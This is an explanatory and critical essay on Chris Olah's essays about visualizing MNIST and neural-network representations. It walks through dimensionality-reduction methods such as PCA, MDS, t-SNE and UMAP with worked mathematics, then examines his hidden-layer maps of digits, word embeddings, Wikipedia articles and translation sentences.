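# Chris Olah's "Visualizing MNIST" and "Visualizing Representations"

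## What are the two essays, and what case do they make for pictures?

*Visualizing MNIST* and *Visualizing Representations* are interactive essays on machine learning that Chris Olah, a Canadian researcher, published on his blog on 9 October 2014 and 16 January 2015. The first compares ways of drawing complicated data in two or three dimensions, using images of handwritten digits as the test case. The second applies these methods to neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples and whose workings remain obscure even to the people who train them. Olah argues that the pictures help people understand both the networks and the data.

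Olah, who had no degree, did most of the work as an intern in Google's deep learning research group, hosted by the engineer Jeff Dean. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he recalls that Dean offered him the place after he gave a talk at Google, and that the internship stretched to two years. Jay (2026), in *200亿美元…史上最贵AI自媒体*, a profile for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, retells Dean's account that when Google's recruiters asked which university Olah attended, Dean had to explain that Olah held a fellowship for leaving university. Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, whose stock market listing in November 2026 drew new attention to the old blog.

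Both essays let the reader hover over a dot to see the digit or word it stands for. Olah thinks this matters a lot, because readers can't tell what a dot is from its position in the picture. He asks for ways to inspect single points and to get an overview, and calls this his personal theory, "based on my whole three months of working on visualizing it".

Olah credits Michael Nielsen and Bret Victor for his interest in interactive pictures. Nielsen, a physicist and writer, ran a seminar on neural networks in Toronto, and Olah told 80,000 Hours that Nielsen treated him much like a graduate student. Nielsen had also written notes on Victor, a designer who builds interactive media for understanding systems, and Olah says Nielsen's thoughts persuaded him to take such media seriously for deep learning. Nielsen's undated *Working notes on cognitive tools*, which may not be the notes Olah had in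 mind, discuss many of the same ideas. In them, Nielsen lists telescopes and microscopes as old examples of cognitive tools and asks how anyone could make sense of a model with a trillion parameters.

### Images as points, layers as transformations

MNIST, the dataset in the title of the 2014 essay, consists of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. If the darkness of each pixel is written as a number between zero and one, an image becomes a list of 28 × 28 = 784 numbers. Mathematicians call such a list a vector and treat it as a point in a space of 784 dimensions, one for each pixel. Nobody can picture that space, but distance in it is calculated as it is on paper, by squaring the difference between two images at each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Two images that differ only at four pixels, fully black in one and fully white in the other, are √4 = 2 apart.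 Very few points in the space look like digits, and when Olah picks points at random in *Visualizing MNIST*, he gets grey noise.

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another, in stages. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds a constant to the sum, and passes the result through a simple function. A layer is a set of neurons that receive the same inputs, and a hidden layer is a layer between the network's input and its output. During training, a program sets the weights automatically. It runs the network on examples, measures the error in the outputs, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times.

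For each image, the neurons in a layer produce a list of values, which is the image's representation at that layer. "Representation" can also refer to the whole dataset as it appears at that layer. A layer of a hundred neurons places every image in a hundred-dimensional space. Dimensionality reduction replaces these long lists with shorter ones while keeping some chosen property of the data. If the shorter lists have two or three values, we can plot them as a map.

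### How a hidden layer separates two curves

Olah's introductory example appears in *Visualizing Representations* and, at greater length, in the April 2014 post *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*. Two curves lie on a plane, and the network has to tell which curve a given point came from. A network with only an input and an output layer can only divide the plane with a straight line, and the curves bend so that no straight line separates them.

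Adding a hidden layer of two neurons between the input and output lets the network bend the plane. Olah's standard example of a layer computes tanh(Wx + b), which transforms the plane in three steps. Multiplying by the table of weights W rotates, stretches or shears it, and adding b shifts it. Applying tanh then squeezes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1, compressing large values much more than small ones. Only tanh bends the plane, since the other two steps keep straight lines straight. Training adjusts W and b until the bent curves are far enough apart for a straight line to pass between them. That line corresponds to a curved boundary in the original plane.

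The same post has a still smaller example. On a number line, class A runs from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B occupies two stretches, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1, so no single cut separates A from B. Suppose the network has two hidden neurons, one that switches on above −1/2 and another that switches on above 1/2. If we simplify by treating each neuron as either off (0) or on (1), the left part of B lands at (0, 0), A lands at (1, 0), and the right part of B lands at (1, 1). The first coordinate minus the second is 1 for everything in A and 0 for everything in B, so a straight line now separates the two classes.

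Bending the plane cannot always separate A from B. Olah proves that if A is a disc and B is a ring around it, a network with only two such neurons per layer cannot separate them, however many layers it has. Each layer either stretches the plane without tearing or folding it, so the ring still surrounds the disc, or flattens it, so points of A and B fall on top of each other. The network he trained on this problem got stuck at about 80% accuracy, but adding a third neuron makes the problem trivial.

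*Origami in N dimensions* (Keup and Helias, 2022) states as a general rule that a classification network must make its classes linearly separable by the final hidden layer. This requirement comes from the usual output layer, which can only separate classes with flat boundaries, and not from classification itself. Olah ran a small test without that layer. He took MNIST networks with a test error of 1%, removed the final layer, and classified each image by the nearest training images in the hidden representation. The error fell by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Nearness in a hidden layer can therefore carry a good deal of information about class, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to draw maps of which images the network places close together.

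### From small networks to large ones

Olah begins his case for pictures in *Visualizing MNIST* with the claim that, at some fundamental level, nobody understands machine learning. He attributes this to the number of dimensions involved, since he considers most of the mathematics and programs simple. Humans evolved to reason fluidly about two and three dimensions and can perhaps manage four, while machine learning works with thousands or millions.

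Olah therefore thinks networks with two or three neurons per layer are easy to understand. To see what one is doing, he writes in *Visualizing Representations*, "we can just look". We can't look directly at networks of practical size, and even his plain MNIST example has 784 input neurons and a hundred hidden ones. But we can use dimensionality reduction to draw the representations at the input and in the hidden layer. When Olah does this, the digit classes look tangled at the input and much more separate in the hidden layer. He concludes that the technique, "thoughtfully applied", helps a lot in understanding neural networks.

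The argument is weakest where it moves from small networks to large ones. With two neurons, a plot shows the whole representation. The viewer can also watch the plane deform from one layer to the next, which provides most of the understanding in the two-curve example. With a hundred neurons, the viewer gets two separate maps, each missing some of the structure, and can't see the operation that leads from one to the other. The maps therefore show that the classes have separated, but not how. Olah acknowledges that no method can keep all the structure of high-dimensional data, so the argument needs some assurance that a map keeps the structure the viewer is relying on.

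Olah also doesn't claim the idea of mapping representations, which he says had become fairly common by 2015. He singles out Andrej Karpathy's map of a network's high-level representation of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. He describes his own contribution as "taking it really seriously and seeing where it goes". That includes meta-SNE, a way of mapping many representations at once, and the proposal that people should use neural networks to visualize data, an approach he considered almost entirely unexplored.

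### Telescopes and missing senses

That proposal takes up half of the 2015 essay, the half that its subtitle, "Deep Learning and Human Beings", refers to. Olah compares a trained network, which turns data into a more accessible form, to a telescope, which turns the sky into something the eye can take in. Looking through a telescope teaches us something about the telescope, especially if its lens is scratched or we can compare it with a better one, but Olah considers what we learn about the stars the remarkable part.

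The background to this is a remark by the mathematician Richard Hamming that dogs smell odours and hear sounds that people cannot, so it should surprise no one that there may also be "unthinkable thoughts". Victor took up the remark in *Media for Thinking the Unthinkable*, a talk he released in May 2013. In *An Ill-Advised Personal Note about "Media for Thinking the Unthinkable"*, Victor (2013) called it the most personal talk he had given. He replied to Hamming that people know about inaudible sounds because they built tools that convert them into something perceptible, as an oscilloscope makes ultrasound visible, and that tools might do the same for thoughts.

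Olah extends this to senses that nobody has. He imagines seeing a whole library at once, including which parts of it resemble each other, or seeing particle collisions as clearly as a photograph. The data already exist, but not in a form the brain can take in. Simply projecting them onto a flat picture usually throws away nearly everything, and summary statistics do little better (he compares fitting standard bell curves to describing clouds as ovals). Human vision works because the brain heavily transforms the raw signal before anyone becomes aware of it. Perhaps a neural network could do that initial processing for data the brain isn't equipped to handle.

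The comparison with microscopes and telescopes may hold, but Olah himself gives the main reason to doubt it. He writes that these instruments succeed because very small and very distant things produce visual data much like the ordinary kind, which the visual system already handles well. A library does not produce such data, so the comparison is appealing because it relies on the easiest case. He also admits to having "no idea" how to optimize a representation for the human brain. Networks learn whatever serves their training task, and whether the result suits a human viewer is partly luck. Olah does not discuss how to check the result. An astronomer can check a telescope by pointing it at a church tower, but no one has an independent view of a library's "true" shape to compare with the map. He presents his own best example, a map of Wikipedia, as a proof of concept and doubts that it is terribly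 useful.

Olah wants to avoid two black boxes. Deep learning is one, since nobody can say what goes on inside the networks. The tools people build with it may become another, giving answers about data that their users cannot think about for themselves. He thinks good interfaces could decide whether AI ends up as a black box or as "a cognitive tool that extends the human mind". Researchers still disagree about how well people will be able to understand the networks themselves. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted over the past year from its long-term programme of fully understanding networks towards work that is more immediately useful for safety.

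### The footnote on support vector machines

One claim ties the two halves together. Olah writes in *Visualizing Representations* that understanding your model "has to imply understanding the data it works on". In support he offers a footnote about support vector machines, a method that sorts data into two classes by finding the flat boundary with the widest gap on either side, often after a fixed transformation of the data. People ask him why the field cannot use understandable models like these instead of neural networks. His answer runs roughly as follows:

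1. You understand support vector machines.
2. You do not understand visual pattern recognition.
3. If support vector machines could solve visual pattern recognition, you would understand it.
4. Therefore, support vector machines cannot solve it.

He draws the same conclusion about every other model a person can really understand. He says he is "pretty serious" about this, though he does not offer it as a proof.

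The argument is valid, and premise 2 was surely true in 2015. The problem is premise 3, which relies on premise 1 and an unstated principle that whoever understands a model understands the task it solves. "Understanding a support vector machine" can mean understanding the learning method, which covers what counts as the best boundary and how the computer finds it. It can also mean understanding one trained machine, including which features of the images its boundary depends on and why those features distinguish a 4 from a 9. Textbooks explain the learning method, so premise 1 is true in the first sense. Premise 3 needs the second sense, because knowing the rule for choosing a boundary does not explain why the chosen boundary works on photographs of dogs.

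The same argument would imply that neural networks cannot solve visual pattern recognition, yet Olah begins the essay by saying that they have revolutionized computer vision. We understand neural networks in the sense in which we understand support vector machines, because we know how they learn. A layer computes tanh(Wx + b) or something similar, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. We do not understand visual pattern recognition, so by Olah's argument neural networks could not solve it. He could rightly reply that nobody understands what a *trained* network has learned, but then he must apply the same standard to support vector machines, and he can no longer assume premise 1 without argument.

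A linear support vector machine for MNIST is fairly easy to read, because it has one weight per pixel for each boundary and you can print the weights as an image. But its performance is limited. *Visualizing MNIST* notes that slicing off the parts of each class that stick out, which is roughly what such a machine does, easily gives around 95% accuracy, and that further progress quickly becomes harder. This is only one model on one dataset, so it doesn't show what a machine with a richer transformation might achieve. The trained boundary of such a machine could also be as hard to read as any network.

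Olah later drew the missing distinction himself, telling 80,000 Hours in 2021 that researchers know how to produce systems that translate or recognize images but have no idea what those systems are doing. In the companion interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he treats what happens inside them as the question that needs answering. He also reported that he and others could by then read whole algorithms off a network's weights, for tasks that no one had known how to program. This is the best evidence for a version of his claim about trained models, that looking inside one may teach you how the task can be done.

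Even so, "imply" is too strong. We can fully understand the network with two neurons that switch on at −1/2 and 1/2, and from it we learn that class A lies between the two thresholds and class B outside them. But we don't learn that A runs from −1/3 to 1/3. The same network would classify the data perfectly if A filled only a tenth of that range, or lay entirely on one side of zero. Fully understanding a model reveals a rule that is sufficient for its task, but the data may have structure that the rule ignores, and finding that structure requires looking at the data too. Olah's maps plot the data points themselves, so the case for pictures doesn't depend on the footnote.

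## How does each method turn handwritten digits into a map?

*Visualizing MNIST* works through six ways of plotting the digits, beginning with the crudest. In every picture, Olah colours each dot by its digit label. None of the methods uses these labels to place the dots, so the colours are a rough test of whether a map puts similar digits together.

### Two pixels, then two directions

The simplest map plots each image by the values of two of its 784 pixels and ignores the other 782. Olah lets the reader choose the pixels. One pair sends many of the zeros to the bottom right and many of the nines to the top left, and another partly separates twos from threes. But there are 306,936 possible pairs, so it isn't surprising that a few work. Olah admits that insights found this way feel fragile and "a lot like luck".

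Principal component analysis (PCA) uses all the pixels at once. Each axis is a direction in the 784-dimensional space, with one weight per pixel. A digit's position on the axis is the sum of its pixel values, each multiplied by that pixel's weight. PCA first picks the direction along which the digits have the most variance, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variance. On MNIST, the first direction puts ones on the left and zeros on the right, because the two digits tend to darken pixels whose weights have opposite signs.

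Like a shadow, a PCA map can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it. Digits far apart on the map are therefore far apart in pixel space, but digits that overlap on the map may be very different. Olah finds the result much better than plotting two raw pixels but "still not terribly good", and concludes that no flat projection of this kind is good enough for MNIST.

### Multidimensional scaling

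Multidimensional scaling (MDS) gives up on projection and lets each digit sit anywhere on the plane. Its aim is to make distances on the map equal to distances in pixel space. If D(i,j) is the distance between digits i and j in pixel space and d(i,j) is their distance on the map, Olah's cost is

C = Σ [D(i,j) − d(i,j)]²

where the sum runs over all i ≠ j. This counts each pair twice, which makes no difference to which map is best. The computer scatters the digits at random and then repeatedly moves them in the direction that lowers the cost. Olah also describes this physically: connect every pair of points with a spring whose natural length is D(i,j), then let go.

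The springs can't all relax, as a small example shows. Take four points that are all at distance 1 from each other. Three of them form an equilateral triangle, but no position on the plane is at distance 1 from all three corners. Suppose we place the points on a square with side s instead. The four sides have length s and the two diagonals have length s√2, so the cost over the six pairs is

4(1 − s)² + 2(1 − s√2)²

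The cost is lowest when the square's side length s is (2 + √2)/4, or about 0.854. The sides are then too short and the diagonals, at about 1.207, are too long, which leaves a cost of about 0.172. Putting the fourth point in the middle of a triangle is worse, with a cost of at least 0.402.

MNIST has the same problem on a much larger scale. Olah's MDS map never comes close to preserving all the distances between images, but the classes begin to separate, especially the 1s. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) calls Olah's version metric MDS and notes that a simpler version, classical MDS, gives the same result as PCA when the distances are straight-line distances.

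### Sammon's mapping

MDS treats an error of one unit as equally bad for close pairs and distant pairs. Sammon's mapping gives close pairs more weight by dividing each squared error by the original distance:

C = Σ [D(i,j) − d(i,j)]² / D(i,j)

Olah reports that this weighting hardly changes the MNIST map. He explains that two similar digits are 4.53 apart in pixel space and two very different digits are 12.0 apart, so the similar pair gets only 12.0/4.53, or about 2.6, times the weight of the different pair.

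Sammon's weighting has a limited effect because few pairs are similar. The ten digits appear in roughly equal numbers, so about 90% of pairs join two different digits. If every same-digit pair were 4.53 apart and every other pair 12.0, the weighting would raise the same-digit share of the total weight from 10% to only about 23%.

The distances are so alike because two versions of the same digit can differ slightly in many places, and these differences add up. There is also much more space far from a point than near it, so even a modest distance from a digit takes in many unrelated images. Such similar distances are a problem for any method that tries to reproduce the distances themselves, and De Bodt and colleagues give them as the main reason MDS often fails to produce useful maps.

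### A graph of nearest neighbours

Olah's next method discards most of the distances. He links each digit to the three digits closest to it in pixel space, which produces a graph, meaning a set of points joined by lines. He then draws the graph by treating the lines as springs and the digits as electric charges that repel one another:

C = Σ 1/d(i,j) + ½ Σ [d(i,j) − D(i,j)]²

The first sum runs over all pairs and the second only over linked pairs. The 1,000 digits in Olah's pictures form 499,500 pairs, with at most 3,000 links. For more than 99% of pairs, the original distance therefore has no direct effect on the map. The digits in these pairs only repel each other, and the springs between linked digits limit how far apart they move.

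Even so, the graph separates the digit classes fairly well, with some overlap. During the optimization, whole clusters visibly slide across each other, held together by links between classes.

The lines also help the reader judge odd placements. Olah points to a single six among the zeros. On an MDS map, nobody could tell whether such a point belonged there or had got stuck on its way somewhere else. Here, the lines connect it to zeros, and hovering over it shows a badly written six that looks more like a zero. This is one of the best demonstrations in the essay because the reader can check the map against the image.

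### t-SNE

t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding (t-SNE) allows digits to be neighbours to different degrees, whereas a link in the graph is either present or absent. Olah explains only this general idea. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) gives the mathematics.

Imagine that digit i picks one other digit at random as its neighbour, and that closer digits are more likely choices. The probability of picking j follows a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on i:

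p(j|i) = exp(−D(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ exp(−D(i,k)² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over every k other than i, so the probabilities add up to 1. The width σᵢ determines how quickly the probability falls with distance. With a width of 3, chosen here for illustration, a digit at Olah's distance of 4.53 is about 950 times as likely to be picked as one at his distance of 12.0. In Sammon's mapping, the same two distances gave a factor of 2.6.

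The user doesn't set the widths directly but chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each digit should have. For each digit, the program searches for the width that gives this value. The formula is

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

H is the entropy of the choice, which measures its uncertainty. If 40 other digits were equally likely to be chosen, and no others could be, the perplexity would be 40. The bell curves are narrower for digits in crowded regions than for isolated ones. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as the typical range for perplexity and use 40 for MNIST.

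The program then averages the two directions, setting p(i,j) = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n for n digits. This ensures that even an outlier, which no other digit would pick, has some influence on the map. On the map itself, a different curve converts distances into probabilities:

q(i,j) = [1 + d(i,j)²]⁻¹ / Σ [1 + d(k,l)²]⁻¹

where the sum runs over all pairs of different points k and l. The aim is now to make the q values match the p values. The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

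C = Σ p(i,j) log [p(i,j) / q(i,j)]

t-SNE heavily penalises separating two close neighbours, because a large p is then multiplied by the logarithm of a large ratio. It penalises placing two unrelated digits side by side only slightly, since their p is almost zero. t-SNE is therefore much better at keeping neighbours together than at arranging distant groups.

### The crowding problem

t-SNE uses a bell curve in pixel space and a different curve on the map. An earlier method, stochastic neighbor embedding (SNE), used bell curves for both and had what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem.

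Suppose the digits vary in ten independent ways, so that the data are locally ten-dimensional. Doubling the radius around a digit then multiplies the volume by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, whereas on a plane it multiplies the area by only four. A digit can therefore have far more moderately distant neighbours than the map can fit at the right distance. If the closest neighbours are in the right place, the others end up too far out. Each of these then pulls inwards slightly, and together the pulls crush everything into the middle and close the gaps between clusters. Sammon's mapping has the same problem.

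On the map, t-SNE uses a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which has much heavier tails than SNE's bell curve, meaning that it falls off more slowly at large distances. Before the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, the bell curve drops to half its peak at a distance of 0.83 and the t-distribution at 1. The bell curve drops to a hundredth of its peak at 2.1, but the t-distribution does so only at 9.9. Close neighbours therefore stay about as close as before, while moderately different digits can sit more than four times as far apart without any penalty. This compensates for the limited space in the plane and explains why t-SNE maps have such wide gaps between clusters.

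### What t-SNE finds in MNIST

Van der Maaten and Hinton compared t-SNE with other methods on 6,000 randomly chosen MNIST digits, after using PCA to reduce each one to 30 numbers. Sammon's mapping produced a ball in which only the zeros, ones and sevens were somewhat separated from the rest. t-SNE separated the ten classes almost perfectly, and most of the digits it put in the wrong cluster were distorted and hard to identify.

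In a further experiment, they mapped 6,000 digits using neighbour information from all 60,000. They linked every digit to its 20 nearest neighbours, then started random walks from each of the 6,000. Each walk ended when it reached another of the 6,000. The share of walks from digit i that ended at digit j became p(j|i). Two digits with many others between them therefore count as close even if their pixels differ a good deal.

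They then tested the map by giving each digit the label of its nearest neighbour. The error was 5.13% on the map and 5.75% on the raw pixels, so the map did slightly better even though it has two numbers per digit instead of 784. The difference is only about 37 digits in 6,000, and some of it probably comes from the 54,000 digits that influenced the map but don't appear on it.

Olah's t-SNE map also shows patterns within the classes. From left to right across their cluster, the ones go from leaning forward to upright to leaning slightly backward. Olah suggests that ones vary mainly in slant because MNIST's creators had already centred and scaled the digits. Van der Maaten and Hinton also saw the slant of the ones in their larger map, so the pattern is unlikely to be a chance result of Olah's 1,000 digits. They also found that the twos vary in "loopiness" and that sevens written in the continental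 style form a small separate cluster.

Another of Olah's maps has two clusters of zeros with a cluster of sixes between them. He treats this as a failure of the optimization, which had reached a local minimum, an arrangement that no small movement can improve even though a better one exists. The continental sevens are also separated from the other sevens, but that split reflects a real difference in handwriting. To tell which kind of split a map shows, the reader has to look at the images or run the program again.

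To avoid bad minima, Olah recommends more data, carefully chosen settings and simulated annealing, in which random noise is added to the positions and gradually reduced. However, van der Maaten and Hinton write that SNE needs annealing but t-SNE does not, because t-SNE's long-range forces can pull separated parts of a cluster back together. Instead, they multiply all the p values by four for the first 50 steps, which makes clusters tight enough to move past each other. They used the same optimization settings for every dataset and found that quality varied little between runs, although the maps can differ.

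Olah's comparison of the six methods is informal. He uses only 1,000 digits so that the pictures will run in a blog post, and says that t-SNE works much better with the full 50,000. He gives no quality scores, such as the share of each digit's nearest neighbours that remain its neighbours on the map. Readers have to judge the maps by how well the colours separate, which favours methods that form clusters. A method could preserve the overall arrangement of the digits very well and still look like a failure.

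### Are three dimensions better than two?

Olah redraws several of the maps in three dimensions and finds "significant gains". The graph improves the most because its clusters no longer overlap, though they remain entangled. MDS also separates the classes much better. t-SNE gains less, because it already leaves so much space between clusters.

The lowest possible cost in three dimensions can't be higher than in two, because a flat map is a three-dimensional map in which every point has height zero. The four points from the MDS example fit perfectly at the corners of a tetrahedron, so the cost falls from 0.172 to zero. But a reader looking at a screen still sees a flat view, in which some points hide others, and has to rotate it. It would take experiments to find out whether people see more this way.

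In *Empirical Guidance on Scatterplot and Dimension Reduction Technique Choices* (Sedlmair, Munzner and Tory, 2013), published a year before Olah's essay, two trained coders rated how clearly the classes stood out in 816 plots, made from 75 datasets with four methods including PCA, MDS and t-SNE. Two-dimensional plots were often good enough, while rotatable three-dimensional plots rarely helped and were often worse. When a two-dimensional plot failed, the most promising remedy was to try a different method in two dimensions. Olah's pictures fit this advice, since switching from MDS to t-SNE separates the digits in two dimensions.

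The study doesn't settle the question for MNIST. One of the two coders was an author, and half of the datasets had seven dimensions or fewer, and none had more than 159. Sedlmair and colleagues used few coders and many datasets because a five-person pilot had suggested that results depend much more on the data than on the viewer.

Later studies are slightly more favorable to three-dimensional maps. In *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of 2D and 3D Projection Techniques*, Tian, Zhai and colleagues (2021) tested 29 methods on eight datasets and asked users for their views. They found that three-dimensional maps add only limited value and take more effort to read, although some show extra structure. In *Viewpoint-Based Quality for Analyzing and Exploring 3D Multidimensional Projections*, Castelein, Tian and colleagues (2023) reported that quality scores in the earlier study improved by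 an average of 3% from two dimensions to three. They also point out that such scores count depth, which the viewer can't see from any one angle. When they gave 22 people a tool for finding good angles, the participants mostly preferred the three-dimensional maps, though this doesn't show that they read them more accurately.

Kraus, Weiler and colleagues (2019) report the most favourable result in *The Impact of Immersion on Cluster Identification Tasks*. Their 18 participants missed a median of 16.7% of clusters in a grid of flat plots, 14.3% in a rotatable plot on a screen and none in virtual reality. However, the researchers had created the data in three dimensions, so only the flat plots left out a dimension in each view. Two- and three-dimensional maps of MNIST both lose most of the data's dimensions.

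Olah is therefore right that a third dimension gives the methods more room, and his graph shows it well. But his claim is too strong as general advice to people who want to understand their data. Researchers mostly use two-dimensional maps. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found two-dimensional plots in 63 of 71 papers and three-dimensional plots in nine.

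### Complementary methods, and where UMAP fits

Olah ends by warning against ranking the methods, since each must sacrifice something. In his summary, PCA preserves linear structure, MDS global geometry, and t-SNE topology, meaning which points are neighbours. He considers the methods complementary.

The review by de Bodt and colleagues supports this with scores, which Olah's essay lacks. They applied six methods to four datasets, none of them MNIST. t-SNE kept the largest share of each point's ten nearest neighbours, while PCA and MDS best preserved the overall pattern of distances. On 23,800 cells from the mouse cortex, PCA and MDS clearly showed three major classes of cell. t-SNE divided the cells into about a dozen families but did not show how those families group into the three classes. A biologist who looked at only one of these maps would miss real structure, so the reviewers advise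 looking at several.

The methods are complementary, but not always equally useful. On 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers from a language model, t-SNE produced clusters for recognizable topics, while MDS produced a blur with no useful structure. The distances between paragraphs were too similar for MDS to reproduce, the same difficulty Olah illustrated with the values 4.53 and 12.0.

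The main new method since Olah's essay is UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which Leland McInnes and colleagues introduced in 2018. Like t-SNE, it pulls neighbours together and pushes all points apart, but its pull is stronger, so its clusters are tighter and more distinct. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, UMAP separated the large topics more clearly, while t-SNE revealed smaller ones, such as individual countries.

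De Bodt and colleagues place t-SNE and UMAP on a spectrum from weaker to stronger attraction. Spring-and-repulsion drawings of nearest-neighbour graphs are on it too, and one popular version, ForceAtlas2, has even stronger attraction than UMAP. UMAP therefore falls between t-SNE and a close relative of the graph drawing in Olah's essay. Someone who already has a t-SNE map will usually learn more about the overall arrangement of the data by adding PCA than by adding UMAP, because PCA preserves information about that arrangement that t-SNE and UMAP both lose.

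## What did Olah find when he mapped hidden layers?

In *Visualizing Representations*, Olah applies these methods to networks ranging from a small digit classifier to a Google translation system. The digit classifier is the MNIST network with a hundred hidden neurons. Olah maps its input and hidden layer as nearest-neighbour graphs, and the digit classes look tangled at the input and much more separate in the hidden layer.

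The separation is reassuring but not surprising, since the usual output layer can't classify digits well unless the hidden layer has already separated the classes to some degree.

### Words

A language network typically receives each word as a list with one entry for every word in the vocabulary. The word's own entry is 1 and the rest are 0. Any two different words are then exactly √2 apart, so these distances don't show that "Paris" is more like "London" than like "elbow". The network compresses this list into a word embedding of a couple of hundred numbers, and training moves words with similar uses closer together. Olah maps the embeddings with t-SNE to see which words are neighbours.

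Olah lets the reader colour the words by their categories in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Regions and people form broad clusters, while body parts, food and units of distance form smaller ones. Nobody gave the network these categories, so the match is evidence that it learned something about meaning. But Olah points to the categories that form clusters and doesn't count those that scatter.

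Directions in an embedding can also have meaning. In another set of embeddings, trained on Wikipedia, Olah finds that the most "masculine" words tend to be about the military, leadership and sport, and the most "feminine" words about reproduction, romance and healthcare. He attributes this pattern to the culture that produced the text.

### A map of Wikipedia

Paragraph vectors extend the idea from words to whole texts. The network learns a list of numbers for each text and uses it to predict the text's words, so texts with similar wording end up close together. Olah's colleagues at Google made a vector for every article in the English Wikipedia, and he mapped a random subset with t-SNE.

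Sports, music, films, species and science take up much of the map. Olah hadn't expected sports to be so large, and he explains that athletes, teams, stadiums and seasons often have their own articles. The map also has smaller groups for topics such as tennis, Bollywood films and human proteins. Counting the articles in each category would also have shown how large sports is, but someone would have had to think of doing that first.

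Dai, Olah and Le (2015) tested paragraph vectors on 4.49 million Wikipedia articles in *Document Embedding with Paragraph Vectors*. Each test triplet had two related articles and a third, less related one. The vectors were correct on a triplet if they placed the related pair closer together, so guessing would score 50%. In one triplet, "Deep learning" should be closer to "Machine learning" than to "Computer network".

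On 172 triplets that the researchers built by hand, paragraph vectors scored 93.0%. A bag of words, which counts an article's words and ignores their order, scored 86.0%, a difference of 12 triplets. The researchers also generated 19,876 triplets automatically, treating two articles as related if Wikipedia lists them in the same category. On these, paragraph vectors scored 78.8% and the bag of words scored 78.3%.

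The hand-built set is small and reflects its makers' judgement, while the generated one depends on Wikipedia's categories, which can be strange. Olah notes that every human falls under "applied ethics". The paragraph vectors also had an advantage, because Dai and colleagues reported the best score from several vector lengths, and the bag of words had no length to adjust. Paragraph vectors are probably better than word counts, but not always by much. On 20,000 triplets of research papers, they scored 85.0% and the bag of words scored 80.4%.

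A triplet test measures how often the full vectors agree with answers fixed in advance. The map can't provide such a score, and t-SNE has changed most of the distances in it. Comparing scores also shows whether the vectors do better than simpler methods, and Olah's claim depends on that. He claims that mapping Wikipedia without a neural network would show only geometric or topological features of the data, while the learned vectors reveal its underlying structure and sometimes its "very meaning". The near-tie on the generated triplets gives this claim little support. A map made from word counts might have shown many of the same topics, but Olah doesn't draw one.

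### Sentences grouped by their first word

Olah concedes that the word and paragraph networks perform contrived tasks and do little to validate his approach. His next example is a network that Ilya Sutskever and colleagues built in 2014 to translate English into French. It consists of two recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and update their internal values at each step. The first turns the English sentence into a list of numbers, and the second produces the French from that list. Olah took the lists for many sentences, just after the network had read the end-of-sentence symbol, and mapped them with t-SNE.

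The sentences were grouped mainly by their first word, which Olah calls "fairly surprising to us". Among sentences that open with a quotation mark, those continuing with "I" and "We" formed separate subclusters. Sentences starting with "This" and "That" sometimes mixed.

This is the strongest case in the essay. The network does a real task, people who worked with it did not expect the result, and a reader can check it by hovering over the sentences. Unlike the separation of the digits, the result doesn't follow from what the network was trained to do.

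Olah offers two possible explanations. The network was about to produce the first French word when he recorded the representation, so it may have been emphasizing the information it needed for that word. Alternatively, the first word may be much harder to translate than the rest, because the network can use the previous French word as a clue for every later word.

Olah tests neither explanation, though both seem testable and both could be true. If the network emphasizes whatever it needs next, a map recorded one word later should depend less on the first word and more on what follows. The network should make more errors on the first word if that word is harder.

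A bias towards the most recent word alone doesn't explain the grouping, since this version of the network processed the first word earliest. The representation must also have contained information about the other words, because the French half had nothing else to work from, but that information had less effect on which sentences were neighbours.

### Two rules for graphics

Olah uses the word "map" to explain why advice for ordinary charts, such as labelling the axes, doesn't help with t-SNE, whose axes have no meaning. He shows a map without hover labels and invites the reader to look at the cluster of male names on the left, which the reader has no way to identify. He then restores the labels and asks the reader to find the body parts, which would require hovering over hundreds of dots.

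Olah therefore holds that readers must be able to inspect single points and get an overview. Interactive graphics are an easy way to do both, but not the only one. Van der Maaten and Hinton did both on paper by drawing every digit at its place on the map, which gives each cluster a recognizable texture, but sentences are too long to draw this way.

Reading individual sentences on the translation map makes it obvious that they are grouped by first word. An overview isn't enough to find this pattern, because colours only reveal categories that someone has thought of, and few people would have thought to colour sentences by their first word.

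### Geometric fingerprints

Olah then returns to MNIST and looks at the overall shape of a representation. He uses PCA, which projects the data without bending it and gives less random results than his other methods.

His example is a network with a hidden layer of five sigmoid neurons. A sigmoid neuron converts its total input x into 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which lies between 0 and 1. The result is close to 0 or 1 unless x is near zero. For example, it is 0.98 at x = 4 and 0.02 at x = −4. The hidden layer therefore turns most images into lists of five numbers near 0 or 1. These lists lie near the 2⁵ = 32 corners of a five-dimensional cube, with some along its edges, and the PCA map looks like the shadow of that cube.

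A ReLU neuron outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Because many outputs are exactly zero, images collect at the origin and along the axes. On the map they look like "spouts" shooting out from the origin.

Olah calls these shapes geometric fingerprints because they identify the type of neuron. A reader who didn't know about them could mistake a corner of the cube for a natural group of digits. The shapes are much easier to see in small layers, because with a hundred sigmoid neurons the cube has about 10³⁰ corners, far more than there are images.

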